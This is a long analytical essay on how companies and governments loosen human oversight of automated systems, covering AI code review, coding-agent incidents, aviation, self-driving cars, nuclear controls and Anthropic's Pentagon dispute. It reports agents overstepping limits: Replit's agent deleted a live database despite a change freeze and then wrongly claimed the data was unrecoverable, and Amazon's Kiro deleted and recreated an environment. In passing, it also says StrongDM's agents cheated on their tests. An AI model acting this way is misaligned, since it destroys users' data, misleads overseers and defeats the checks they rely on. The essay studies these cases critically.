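OpenAI made reading the code optional for one team. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that OpenAI's agent Codex wrote entirely, producing about a million lines in five months. People "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". Agents review each other's work and often merge their own changes. Lopopolo writes that "humans always remain in the loop", meaning that they set priorities and check results, but agents can merge a change without any human involvement.

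Careful reading was hardly possible at that pace. If an engineer can properly review 400 lines an hour, a million lines take 2,500 hours, and the three engineers who began the project had about 2,600 working hours between them in five months. In an interview with the software company Tessl, Lopopolo described coming to trust the quality of the code. According to Tessl, that trust "arrived by necessity" when a third engineer joined and the team began producing code faster than it could review it.

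The fact that the method was necessary does not show that the code was good. The stakes were fairly low, however, because the product was a test version used mainly inside OpenAI, where the team could fix mistakes quickly. Lopopolo warns others not to assume the method will work for them without similar investment. Working so fast also meant that his engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", until they wrote down their standards and had agents do most of the cleaning.

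### Meta's attempt to sort changes by risk

Meta has tried to keep people reading the changes most likely to cause trouble. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a year the average change merged by a person roughly doubled in size, and each developer made 51% more changes. Together, these imply about three times as much code per developer. Reviewers could not keep up, and the share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

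Meta's system, RADAR, first checks whether a change is eligible, excluding code that affects financial reporting, for example. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, and an AI reviewer looks for bugs and security problems. If the change passes these checks and some automated tests, RADAR can merge it without a human reading it. By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

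Adams and colleagues report that engineers reversed changes that went through RADAR a third as often as other changes, and that the RADAR changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. The comparison is weak evidence of the quality of the automated review, because RADAR picks the safest changes. In one illustration from the paper, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate, whoever reviewed them. Meta could measure what human readers add by sending them a random sample of eligible changes and comparing the results with those for the rest.

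I still think Meta was mostly justified in relaxing human review. It started with low-risk changes and monitored the results as it raised the limits. Each type of AI-written maintenance task must go 60 days without an incident before its changes can skip human review, and Meta can permanently block a type that causes one. The evidence comes from Meta's own staff, but the company would suffer the outages if they were wrong.

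### What happens to review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a less deliberate change at a mid-sized software company, which it studied from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company almost reached that goal in ten months, and by then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

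The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and looked at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests, and these were also larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. The remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer had already listed the problems. But a reviewer with twice as many pull requests and no extra time can spend only half as long on each.

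Developers reversed or fixed merged changes at about the same rates as before. This is the best evidence here that code need not get worse when people read less of it. But at the same rate, twice as many changes produce about twice as many faults, and some faults take longer than a few months to appear. The study's careful design applies mainly to its findings on output. Its findings on review are trends at one company, which may have had other causes.

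Other companies show similar strain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) discusses a 2025 Faros AI study of over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the average one was 154% larger and review took 91% longer, according to the paper. Bug counts rose by 9%. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, so AI may not have caused all of these differences.

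Public projects on GitHub leave a visible record of who reviewed what. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared changes by agents and by people in the same projects. Among the changes that received any review, the reviewers were:

| Reviewers | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI agents | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| AI agents and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
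| Only people | 8.1% | 25.2% |

About 71% of the agent-written changes received a review, but a person left a recorded review on only roughly 30% of them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a similar result from another study, which found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. People can read code without leaving a comment, so the true share of unread changes is lower than these figures suggest. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent. The table also shows that AI now reviews much of the code people write, so the lack of human review is not limited to agents' work.

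By one measure, review in public projects has increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects with agent-written changes that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Automated reviewers may account for part of the drop, but it suggests that some projects began carelessly and became stricter.

AI reviewers also vary in usefulness. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Maintainers may have left unpromising changes to the AI, which would explain some of the gap. But in most of the 98 AI-reviewed changes that projects closed without merging, under a third of the AI's comments were useful. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*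 (2026) found that developers at a large multinational who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### Replit's deleted database

Reading code before a merge does not protect a live system from an agent that can act on it directly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

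Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Both controls were only instructions, and no software enforced them. The agent afterwards produced a confession that mentioned panic, but a language model's explanation of its own actions is poor evidence of what caused them. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it manually.

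Replit accepted the blame, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". SaaStr reports that within 72 hours he announced automatic separation of the development and live databases. Replit also improved its recovery tools and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database and, for most apps, can see live data only through a read-only copy.

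Replit therefore relied mainly on taking away the agent's ability to do the damage, rather than on restoring human sign-off. This is probably the better remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder, which cited a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter.

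Amazon blamed "user error, not AI". It said someone had misconfigured an access role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it.

Both accounts can be true. The role gave the agent too much power, and the agent used it in a way that an engineer with the same access might not have. Amazon responded by adding "mandatory peer review for production access", which means a second person now has to agree before someone gets access to the live system. Amazon therefore strengthened human control after the harm, while denying that AI was at fault.

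Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false".

The next dispute concerned a nearly six-hour outage of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, safeguards for some new uses of AI were "not yet fully established", and junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

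Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements. The sign-off rule may already have existed, which would make the denial compatible with the note. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. It also cites the Financial Times' finding that someone deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

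If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, having a human in the loop didn't prevent the incident. The engineer could have rejected the advice but had no reason to think it was out of date. A senior colleague would have caught the mistake only by knowing the system better than the wiki described it.

### Whether someone needs to understand the code

The argument for automated checks is that they stay equally thorough however many changes there are. A company can run thousands of tests on every change, while a reviewer with 30 pull requests waiting may read the first few properly and skim the rest. At the company He and colleagues studied, people read less, but the rate of reversed changes did not rise. I think this argument is mostly right for routine changes that are easy to undo.

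But teams also use review to learn how their software works. Adams and colleagues describe it as a main way for Meta's engineers to coordinate. If agents write and review the code, it can pass every test even though nobody on the team can explain the system when something unexpected breaks. Pilots who seldom fly by hand face a similar problem when the automation fails. The software team would also have to rely on an agent's account of what went wrong. Lemkin did that at first, and told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent.

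Research is mixed on whether AI tools make code harder to understand and maintain. He et al. cite work suggesting that the tools weaken developers' understanding of their code, but also a controlled experiment that found no disadvantage when developers later extended code that others had written with AI. A person had helped write the original code in that experiment, so it doesn't show what happens when agents write all of it. Lopopolo says OpenAI does not yet know how well a product written entirely by agents will hold together over the years.

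Companies could test whether engineers still understand an agent-written service by planting a fault in it, switching the agent off and timing how long the engineers take to find the fault. They could run the same test on older, human-written code, a fair comparison because large companies have always had programs that no current employee understands.

If people have time to read only some of the code, they should probably start with the tests. *Harness Engineering*, published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends directing human input to where it matters most. Many public projects, however, review tests less often than bug fixes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A team that stops reading the code depends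 on its tests to find mistakes, and StrongDM's agents cheated on theirs. Changes to tests are therefore riskier than they look, even though they can't break the product. Meta still has a person read AI-written maintenance tasks with "test" in their names.

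## Habit, evidence or pressure: what the cases show

In all eight cases below, a government or company loosened human control or considered doing so. All were under some pressure, but they differed widely in how much evidence they gathered first.

| Case | Promise | Change | Evidence beforehand | Main pressure | Reversal after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon weapons directive | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Rewrite ordered in 2026, not yet public | Order cites no test results | Foreign competition | No public case |
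| British weapons policy | Weapons "always" under human control | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | No published error rates | Enemies without the same limits | None |
| Airliner crews | A legal minimum crew | Five to two; one-pilot cruise not approved | Millions of two-crew flights; no proof of equal safety with one pilot | Airlines' costs | Two-pilot rule still in force |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots have final authority | Software gained more power over the tail | Simulator tests that left out other alarms | Competition with Airbus | Full redesign |
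| Tesla driver assistance | Hands on the wheel, constant attention | Longer glances away; hands rule dropped for newer cars | No published test of the looser settings | Customer demand and Tesla's ambitions | Partial, in the 2023 recall |
| Safety operators | A trained person ready to take over | Two to one at Uber; none in many Waymo and Tesla cars | Substantial at Waymo, thin at Tesla, none on attention at Uber | Staff costs and the race to launch | Uber restored the second person |
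| Coding agents' commands | The user approves risky actions | A classifier decides by default | Large tests that the seller ran or arranged | Users' impatience | None |
| Coding agents' code | A person reads it before use | AI alone reviews some of it | Incident data at Meta; no defect rates from StrongDM | Volume of code | Amazon and Replit restricted access to live systems |

Pressure alone doesn't distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones. Airlines wanted lower wage bills when they moved to two-pilot crews, but the accident record still supported the change. Waymo had as much to gain from driverless rides as Tesla did. A motive is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't determine what the evidence will show.

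Habit is harder to place in the table because it mostly affects the people who watch a system, while other people usually decide how much watching it needs.

### How a person stops noticing warnings

The best measurements of habituation come from computer security, where software can show the same warning many times and record each response. But *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists 11 earlier studies, seven of which inferred habituation without measuring it. In one of the seven, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. They may have been right, but people also ignore warnings that they don't understand or don't believe.

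Vance and colleagues measured the effect directly. Each of fifteen people lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five days, looking at images that included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or zooming. The researchers mixed in new pictures of ordinary software to tell habituation from tiredness.

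Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. Participants' eyes also stopped at fewer points on each warning, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings held attention better.

Nobody in the scanner had to act on a warning, so the team also ran a field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. They had been told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on the list. They saw about five permission warnings a day, far fewer than a busy user of a coding agent might see.

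At the start, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

Some of this decline may have causes other than habituation. Students who installed a forbidden app without harm learned something about the risk, and those who rejected one had to find another. But both groups had these experiences, and only the look of the warning differed, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that fading attention matters. The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings could come from habituation or from these experiences.

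Of the 134 students who signed up, 32 took part too briefly to count, which weakens the sample. Still, the result agrees with a 2013 online experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, in which only 14% of users immediately noticed a change to a message they had seen many times in quick succession. Almost the same share of Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, refused the planted command, though the tasks were different enough that the match may be a coincidence.

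### What happens when the machine fails

Complacency is harder to study than habituation because there may be no signal to respond to. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This fits an Uber operator with a tablet to fill in better than a lone pilot at night, who has too little to do. Perhaps bored people take up a competing task, as the operator in Tempe did with her phone.

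The findings on drivers are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that only some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when partial automation was on.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the view that more automation improves people's performance while it works but worsens it when the automation fails and they have to take over. This is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has further to fall. Three of them had helped test it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated and compared that ranking with people's performance. The correlation could range from −1, if more automation always went with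 worse performance, to +1, if it always went with better performance.

While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34 across the nine experiments that measured this. The difference was largest in experiments where the more automated system chose what to do and the less automated one only analysed information. There the figures were +0.68 and −0.90, though the −0.90 appears to be based on only two experiments.

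If that finding holds, the step from advising to choosing deserves the most caution. A person still makes the decision when a targeting display highlights a truck, but not when a drone picks the truck itself. A similar change happened in coding agents when a classifier began to approve commands.

However, most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. They also doubt that general findings of this kind can predict performance in a complex workplace. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures were not a fair test. The dispute is unresolved, so the trade-off is better established for students in laboratories than for airline pilots or air-defence crews. Air France 447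 looks like an example of it, but one accident can't settle the dispute.

### Habit in an organisation

No instrument measures an organisation's attention, so Vaughan had to work from NASA's archives and congressional staff from Boeing's records, in both cases after people had died. Someone who knows the outcome tends to see every worried email as a missed warning. The same records might look quite ordinary if the aircraft had flown safely for 30 years.

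A better test would begin before any accident. At each decision, managers would record the failure rate they expected and the rate they would accept. Researchers could then check whether the acceptable rate rose after long periods without an accident. None of the organisations in the eight cases seems to have published such a record.

The FAA's review of its single-pilot exemptions for Cessna Citations comes a little closer. The agency checked training companies whether or not their customers had crashed, and still found widespread failures to follow the conditions. This suggests that lapses can become common without a disaster to expose them. But we don't know whether the companies' standards slipped over 40 years or whether some were careless from the start.

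Individuals and organisations also recover differently. A person's attention partly returns on its own after a night's sleep, while an organisation's looser rule stays in force until somebody changes it, even if everyone who remembers the old rule has left. Managers can restore a rule by giving an order, as Uber did when it put a second person back in its cars, but an order can't make a driver find the thousandth warning as striking as the first.

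Individual habit can also influence an organisation's decisions. Anthropic gave its users' inattention to permission prompts as a reason to stop asking for their permission. This is the clearest case of habituation helping to change the promise itself, as well as how people kept it.

### Better systems, money, rivals, enemies and users

Boeing accepted repeated MCAS activations within days, before the MAX had carried a passenger. If habit were the main reason that organisations loosen control, they would instead do so after long uneventful periods, whatever their competitors or customers wanted. Five other explanations are worth testing, and the evidence for each would look different.

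**Better systems.** If human control loosened because the systems got better, it would loosen after measured improvements and stop loosening where tests came out badly. Automatic landing, two-pilot crews and most of Waymo's expansion fit this pattern well. Kahn sees the same progress in weapons, from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War to laser-guided and then GPS-guided bombs, each of which took over more of the aiming. She goes too far in claiming that mandating human control "has never been standard practice", since the law has long required pilots in airliners. Her history still shows that people often hand over a task because a machine does it better.

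Improvements in the systems don't explain the timing of several other changes. Tesla removed its safety monitors in Austin about two months before it published figures that could justify doing so. Uber went from two operators per car to one after improving a tablet used for note-taking, but the tablet didn't help the car detect pedestrians.

If money were decisive, organisations would first remove the people they pay, and would have little interest in changes that saved nothing. Uber's decision let it run more cars with the same staff. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to make new software look minor. One-pilot cruise fits less well, because the researchers who studied it for EASA expected no economic benefit unless pilots worked longer hours. The manufacturers may have been more hopeful that regulators would allow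 longer hours. Cost also doesn't explain why Tesla lets drivers look away for longer, since it doesn't pay them.

If **competition** were the cause, rivals would probably move at nearly the same time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all introduced or began to favour automatic review of their agents' actions between March and May 2026. But better AI models also reached all three companies at about the same time, so improved technology would explain the timing equally well. The evidence for competition is stronger at Boeing, which put larger engines on an old design because it believed that Airbus had left it no time for a new one.

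**An enemy without the same restraint.** If armies loosen control because their enemies show less restraint, we would expect them to do so mainly where an enemy could exploit that control. Terminal guidance fits this explanation closely, because jamming is worst in the last few hundred metres, where the drone's computer takes over. The Pentagon's directive fits poorly, because it already allowed for autonomous weapons in 2012, long before the present drone war. Pressure from enemies probably explains the hurry of 2026 better than it explains the original permission.

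Annett and Giordano write that friction in command used to force officers to pause and reflect, and that AI removes that friction. They treat faster war as inevitable, but an attacker can often choose when to strike, and some of the pressure for speed comes from the attacker's own plan.

If user demand drove the change, users would get around a safeguard before the company relaxed it. Users of coding agents did this, writing rules to avoid prompts before Anthropic changed the default. Tesla's customers also complained about warnings. But the 737 MAX's pilots could hardly have demanded the software, because they didn't know it existed, and pilots' unions campaigned against letting one pilot fly alone during cruise.

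Eight cases are too few to rank causes that overlap this much. Still, user demand seems most important for coding agents, military competition for weapons, and commercial pressure for cars and aircraft. Better technology made most of the changes possible but determined the speed of only some. Habit better explains why the remaining supervisors stopped catching mistakes.

### How small steps lead further than anyone planned

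Few people would have bought a Tesla in 2015 if they had expected its maker to one day condone texting at the wheel. Boeing's engineers would probably also have rejected the final version of MCAS if someone had proposed it at the start, since the version they had built for a military tanker had more safeguards. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) gives a good account of how such things happen. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you may like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose.

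His street-camera example shows that this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of voters want no police cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of the voters in each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. Plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for them, the objection to the cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60%, so the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about what they most opposed.

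Military drones may be following this path. An army that puts a small computer in each drone so that it can finish an attack when its signal is jammed has already bought most of what it needs to let the drone choose targets. Adding that ability may require little more than new software.

Volokh describes several other mechanisms, and three of them fit these cases well:

- *Small changes escape attention.* People have limited time, so they save their scrutiny for big decisions and defer to experts on little ones. Reviewers treated the stronger MCAS as a revision of something they already knew. Reporters are also less likely to cover the sixth step in a series than the first.
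- *People misjudge the early results.* They may credit a change with an improvement that had another cause, especially if its supporters do the measuring. Tesla's crash comparisons could mislead regulators in this way. Volokh suggests that people who fear the next step should insist on a sound evaluation as a condition of the first.
- *The first step creates supporters for the next.* A new programme gives its staff and suppliers a reason to want more of it. The huge budget increase that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group would create many such supporters.

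The order of the options matters too. Volokh cites an experiment in which people split evenly between a basic camera and a mid-range one. When the researchers added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-range camera to the basic one by more than two and a half to one. A safety monitor in the passenger seat may likewise look moderate once a company has proposed a car with nobody in it.

Officials also have to justify their actions, which is central to the theory in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a later article on slippery slopes. The reason they give for one step may support a much larger one. Carns defended removing the human by pointing to missiles that already find their own targets, and the same reasoning would apply to almost any weapon that searches a set area.

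Small steps often don't lead to larger ones, however. Volokh thinks they are unlikely to when people are well informed, have time to consider each step, and would rather accept a moderate position than the extreme opposed to their own view. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want plain cameras and 30% want face recognition, the middle group can join the third to install plain cameras and then join the first to block face recognition. A firm legal limit can also prevent further steps. Airlines cut cockpit crews from five to two, and the number has stayed at two for more than 40 years.

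Fear of a slippery slope can also do harm by blocking a first step that is good in itself. Pilots' unions, for example, have a reason to oppose equipment that detects a drowsy pilot. It could make two-pilot flights safer, but it would also make one-pilot flights easier to approve.

Volokh wrote mainly about voters, legislators and judges, whose views differ, but a company's leaders may have wanted the last step from the beginning. Tesla has long aimed to sell cars that need no driver, so its managers' small steps look planned. Regulators and customers, however, may end up with an outcome they would not have agreed to at the start.

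### The promises nobody writes about

All these explanations come from cases that somebody noticed, often because they ended badly, and this can make carelessness look more common than it is. Suppose 100 organisations loosen a promise of human control, 50 carefully, with adequate evidence, and 50 carelessly, without it. One of the careful organisations and five of the careless ones then have a disaster. Investigators who study those six cases will find carelessness in five of them, although only half of the 100 organisations were careless. They will also miss the 45 careless organisations that had no disaster.

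Investigators examined the 737 MAX, Uber and Tesla because people had died. The coding companies and Waymo mostly chose to publish their own data, and a company is more likely to do that when the results are favorable. The Pentagon discloses almost nothing about its weapon reviews. A blank under "evidence beforehand" may therefore mean that nobody gathered any evidence, or that it is secret.

Kept promises are the hardest to find. A company that still puts two people in every test car gives reporters little to write about, and an engineer who turns down a risky shortcut may leave no record. Volokh recommends studying cases where a slippery slope seemed likely but did not occur. Researchers could also start from a complete list, such as every company that received a permit to test self-driving cars in a given year, and follow all of them whether or not their cars crashed.

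Public software projects already allow something like this, because their records cover both careful and careless projects. The share of projects that merged every agent-written change without review fell, which suggests that many became stricter without a famous disaster to prompt them. Some of the new reviewers, however, were probably machines.

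## What made some commitments last

The rule that an airliner needs two pilots has stayed in force for forty years as autopilots have improved. Tesla's instruction to keep hands on the wheel lasted about ten years for most of its cars. The pilot rule is a law, while Tesla's instruction was a line in a manual, but they differed in other ways too. The table lists seven features that might make a promise last, each with a case that had it and one that lacked it.

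| Feature | A case that had it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | MCAS after the redesign, never stronger than a pilot can counter with the column | Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Force of law | Two pilots in an airliner | The Pentagon's directive, which a defence secretary can reissue |
| Approval by an outside body | One-pilot cruise in Europe | Uber's road tests in Arizona |
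| Burden of proof on whoever wants less control | One-pilot cruise in Europe | The FAA's exemptions for Cessna Citations |
| A group able to object | Airline pilots' unions | 737 MAX pilots, who had not heard of MCAS |
| Physical or technical barrier | Replit's agent after the company separated its databases | The same agent earlier, with only a written order to stop |
| Public reporting of exceptions | Takeovers by safety operators in California | Waivers of the Pentagon's weapons review |

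The two-pilot rule has nearly all of these features, so we can't tell from its survival which of them mattered. It is more useful to compare cases that differ in fewer ways, such as the Citation exemptions and one-pilot cruise. Both needed a regulator's consent to a smaller crew, and neither regulator had good evidence. The FAA in effect needed proof of harm to refuse, while EASA needed proof of safety to agree, and this difference probably decided both cases.

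Precise wording does little by itself to make a commitment last. The instruction "hands on the wheel" could hardly be more precise, and Tesla still dropped it for newer cars. Precise wording does make contradictions easy to spot, which is how NHTSA came to ask Tesla about its manual.

When a commitment is written into law, people have to change it openly, but a legislature or regulator can still make a bad change. Outside approval is only as reliable as the information the applicant supplies, as the FAA learned from Boeing. Unions can block good changes as well as bad ones. Union opposition at Ansett kept flight engineers in its 767s after the safety argument for them had failed.

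### Nuclear weapons: locks and pairs of people

Nuclear weapons are the strongest example of lasting human control, and some of the controls are built into the hardware. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the crew normally doesn't have. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

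Some commanders disliked the locks because a weapon that can't fire without permission might also fail to fire when ordered. Britain still accepts this argument for its Trident submarines. Their crews can launch without a code from London, because an attack might destroy the government before it could send one, but several people aboard must cooperate.

A lock can also be installed without restricting anyone. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

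The two-person rule adds a human barrier by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes. Each of the two people must know enough to recognise a wrong step by the other. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn alone. The rule protects against a rogue crew, but it doesn't apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

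Even procedures for handling nuclear weapons have lapsed. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to a base in Louisiana the next day. Several people skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads, and for about 36 hours nobody knew the weapons were missing. Air Force investigators blamed a decline in weapons-handling standards at both bases. The warheads were never close to exploding, because arming them took separate steps that nobody had carried out. The Air Force dismissed several commanders and tightened its procedures.

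### What American law says about AI and nuclear weapons

The newer promises to keep AI out of nuclear decisions are mostly weaker than the locks.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Locks and two-person rules | Access to weapons and the act of launching | Binding on the forces, and partly physical |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | Human action in carrying out a president's decision | Enacted, but only as a statement of policy |
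| White House framework of October 2024 | Human role in informing and carrying out that decision | Bound agencies when issued; now uncertain |
| Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Declared only |
| Senate committee draft of June 2026 | A ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate | Not law by early December |

The 2025 provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, declares that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. It forbids nothing, sets no penalty, and requires no official to certify compliance. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, overstated its effect when it announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making.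 Still, Congress would have to repeal or amend the statement to withdraw it, which makes it somewhat more durable than a speech.

The executive branch went further than the statute in one respect. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, quotes the 2024 framework's ban on using AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. "Informing" would include early warning of an attack. The statute protects human action only in executing the decision, and it describes early-warning networks as a place where AI could help.

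In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. If software had sent the same alarm straight to a leader, the leader would still have made the final decision personally, but without Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false.

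The framework accompanied a Biden memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The framework's ban may therefore have lapsed, although other nuclear orders could contain the same rule.

In May 2024 an American diplomat, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to promise that humans alone would decide on nuclear use, as the United States, Britain and France had done. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control of that decision when they met in Lima that November. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the policy in section 1638 of the bill as one both men had agreed on. Their statement wasn't a treaty, provided no inspections, and left each country to decide what counts as human control. It is still useful, because a Chinese or American official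 who proposed automating a launch would now have to contradict a president's public position.

The Senate committee's draft would be the first outright statutory ban. It would still leave gaps, because the committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association.

Nuclear controls had advantages that coding agents and cars lack. Officers don't approve real launches routinely, so they can't become habituated to them as programmers do to permission prompts. There are also no customers pressing for faster locks, and both sides had a strong reason to fear an accident. Pressure for speed still existed, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered making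 it fully automatic but kept officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 a supplier tried to restrain a government, unlike in the nuclear case, where a government restrained its own forces. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for military work but ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), and a contract worth $200 million collapsed when the company refused.

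The Pentagon then went well beyond ending the contract. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic estimates in a lawsuit that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even if that figure is too high, the penalty was clearly much larger than the contract.

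Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance on that scale violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. His concern resembles the old objection to nuclear locks, that a safeguard might stop a weapon from working when it is needed. His position can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service. Existing Pentagon policy also allowed some autonomous weapons.

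The argument about operations is weaker against a limit that both sides know about beforehand, because a commander who knows that Claude may not control an autonomous drone can buy other software for the drone. The argument is stronger if the model might refuse in the middle of a mission, or if the supplier could switch it off.

Courts have split over the government's actions against Anthropic. In late August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin also found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*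 that her order left the military free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and rejected the claim of retaliation. They held that Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, which did not require finding that such a shutdown was likely.

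After that ruling, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of military contracts but could not enforce the wider boycott that Lin had blocked. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

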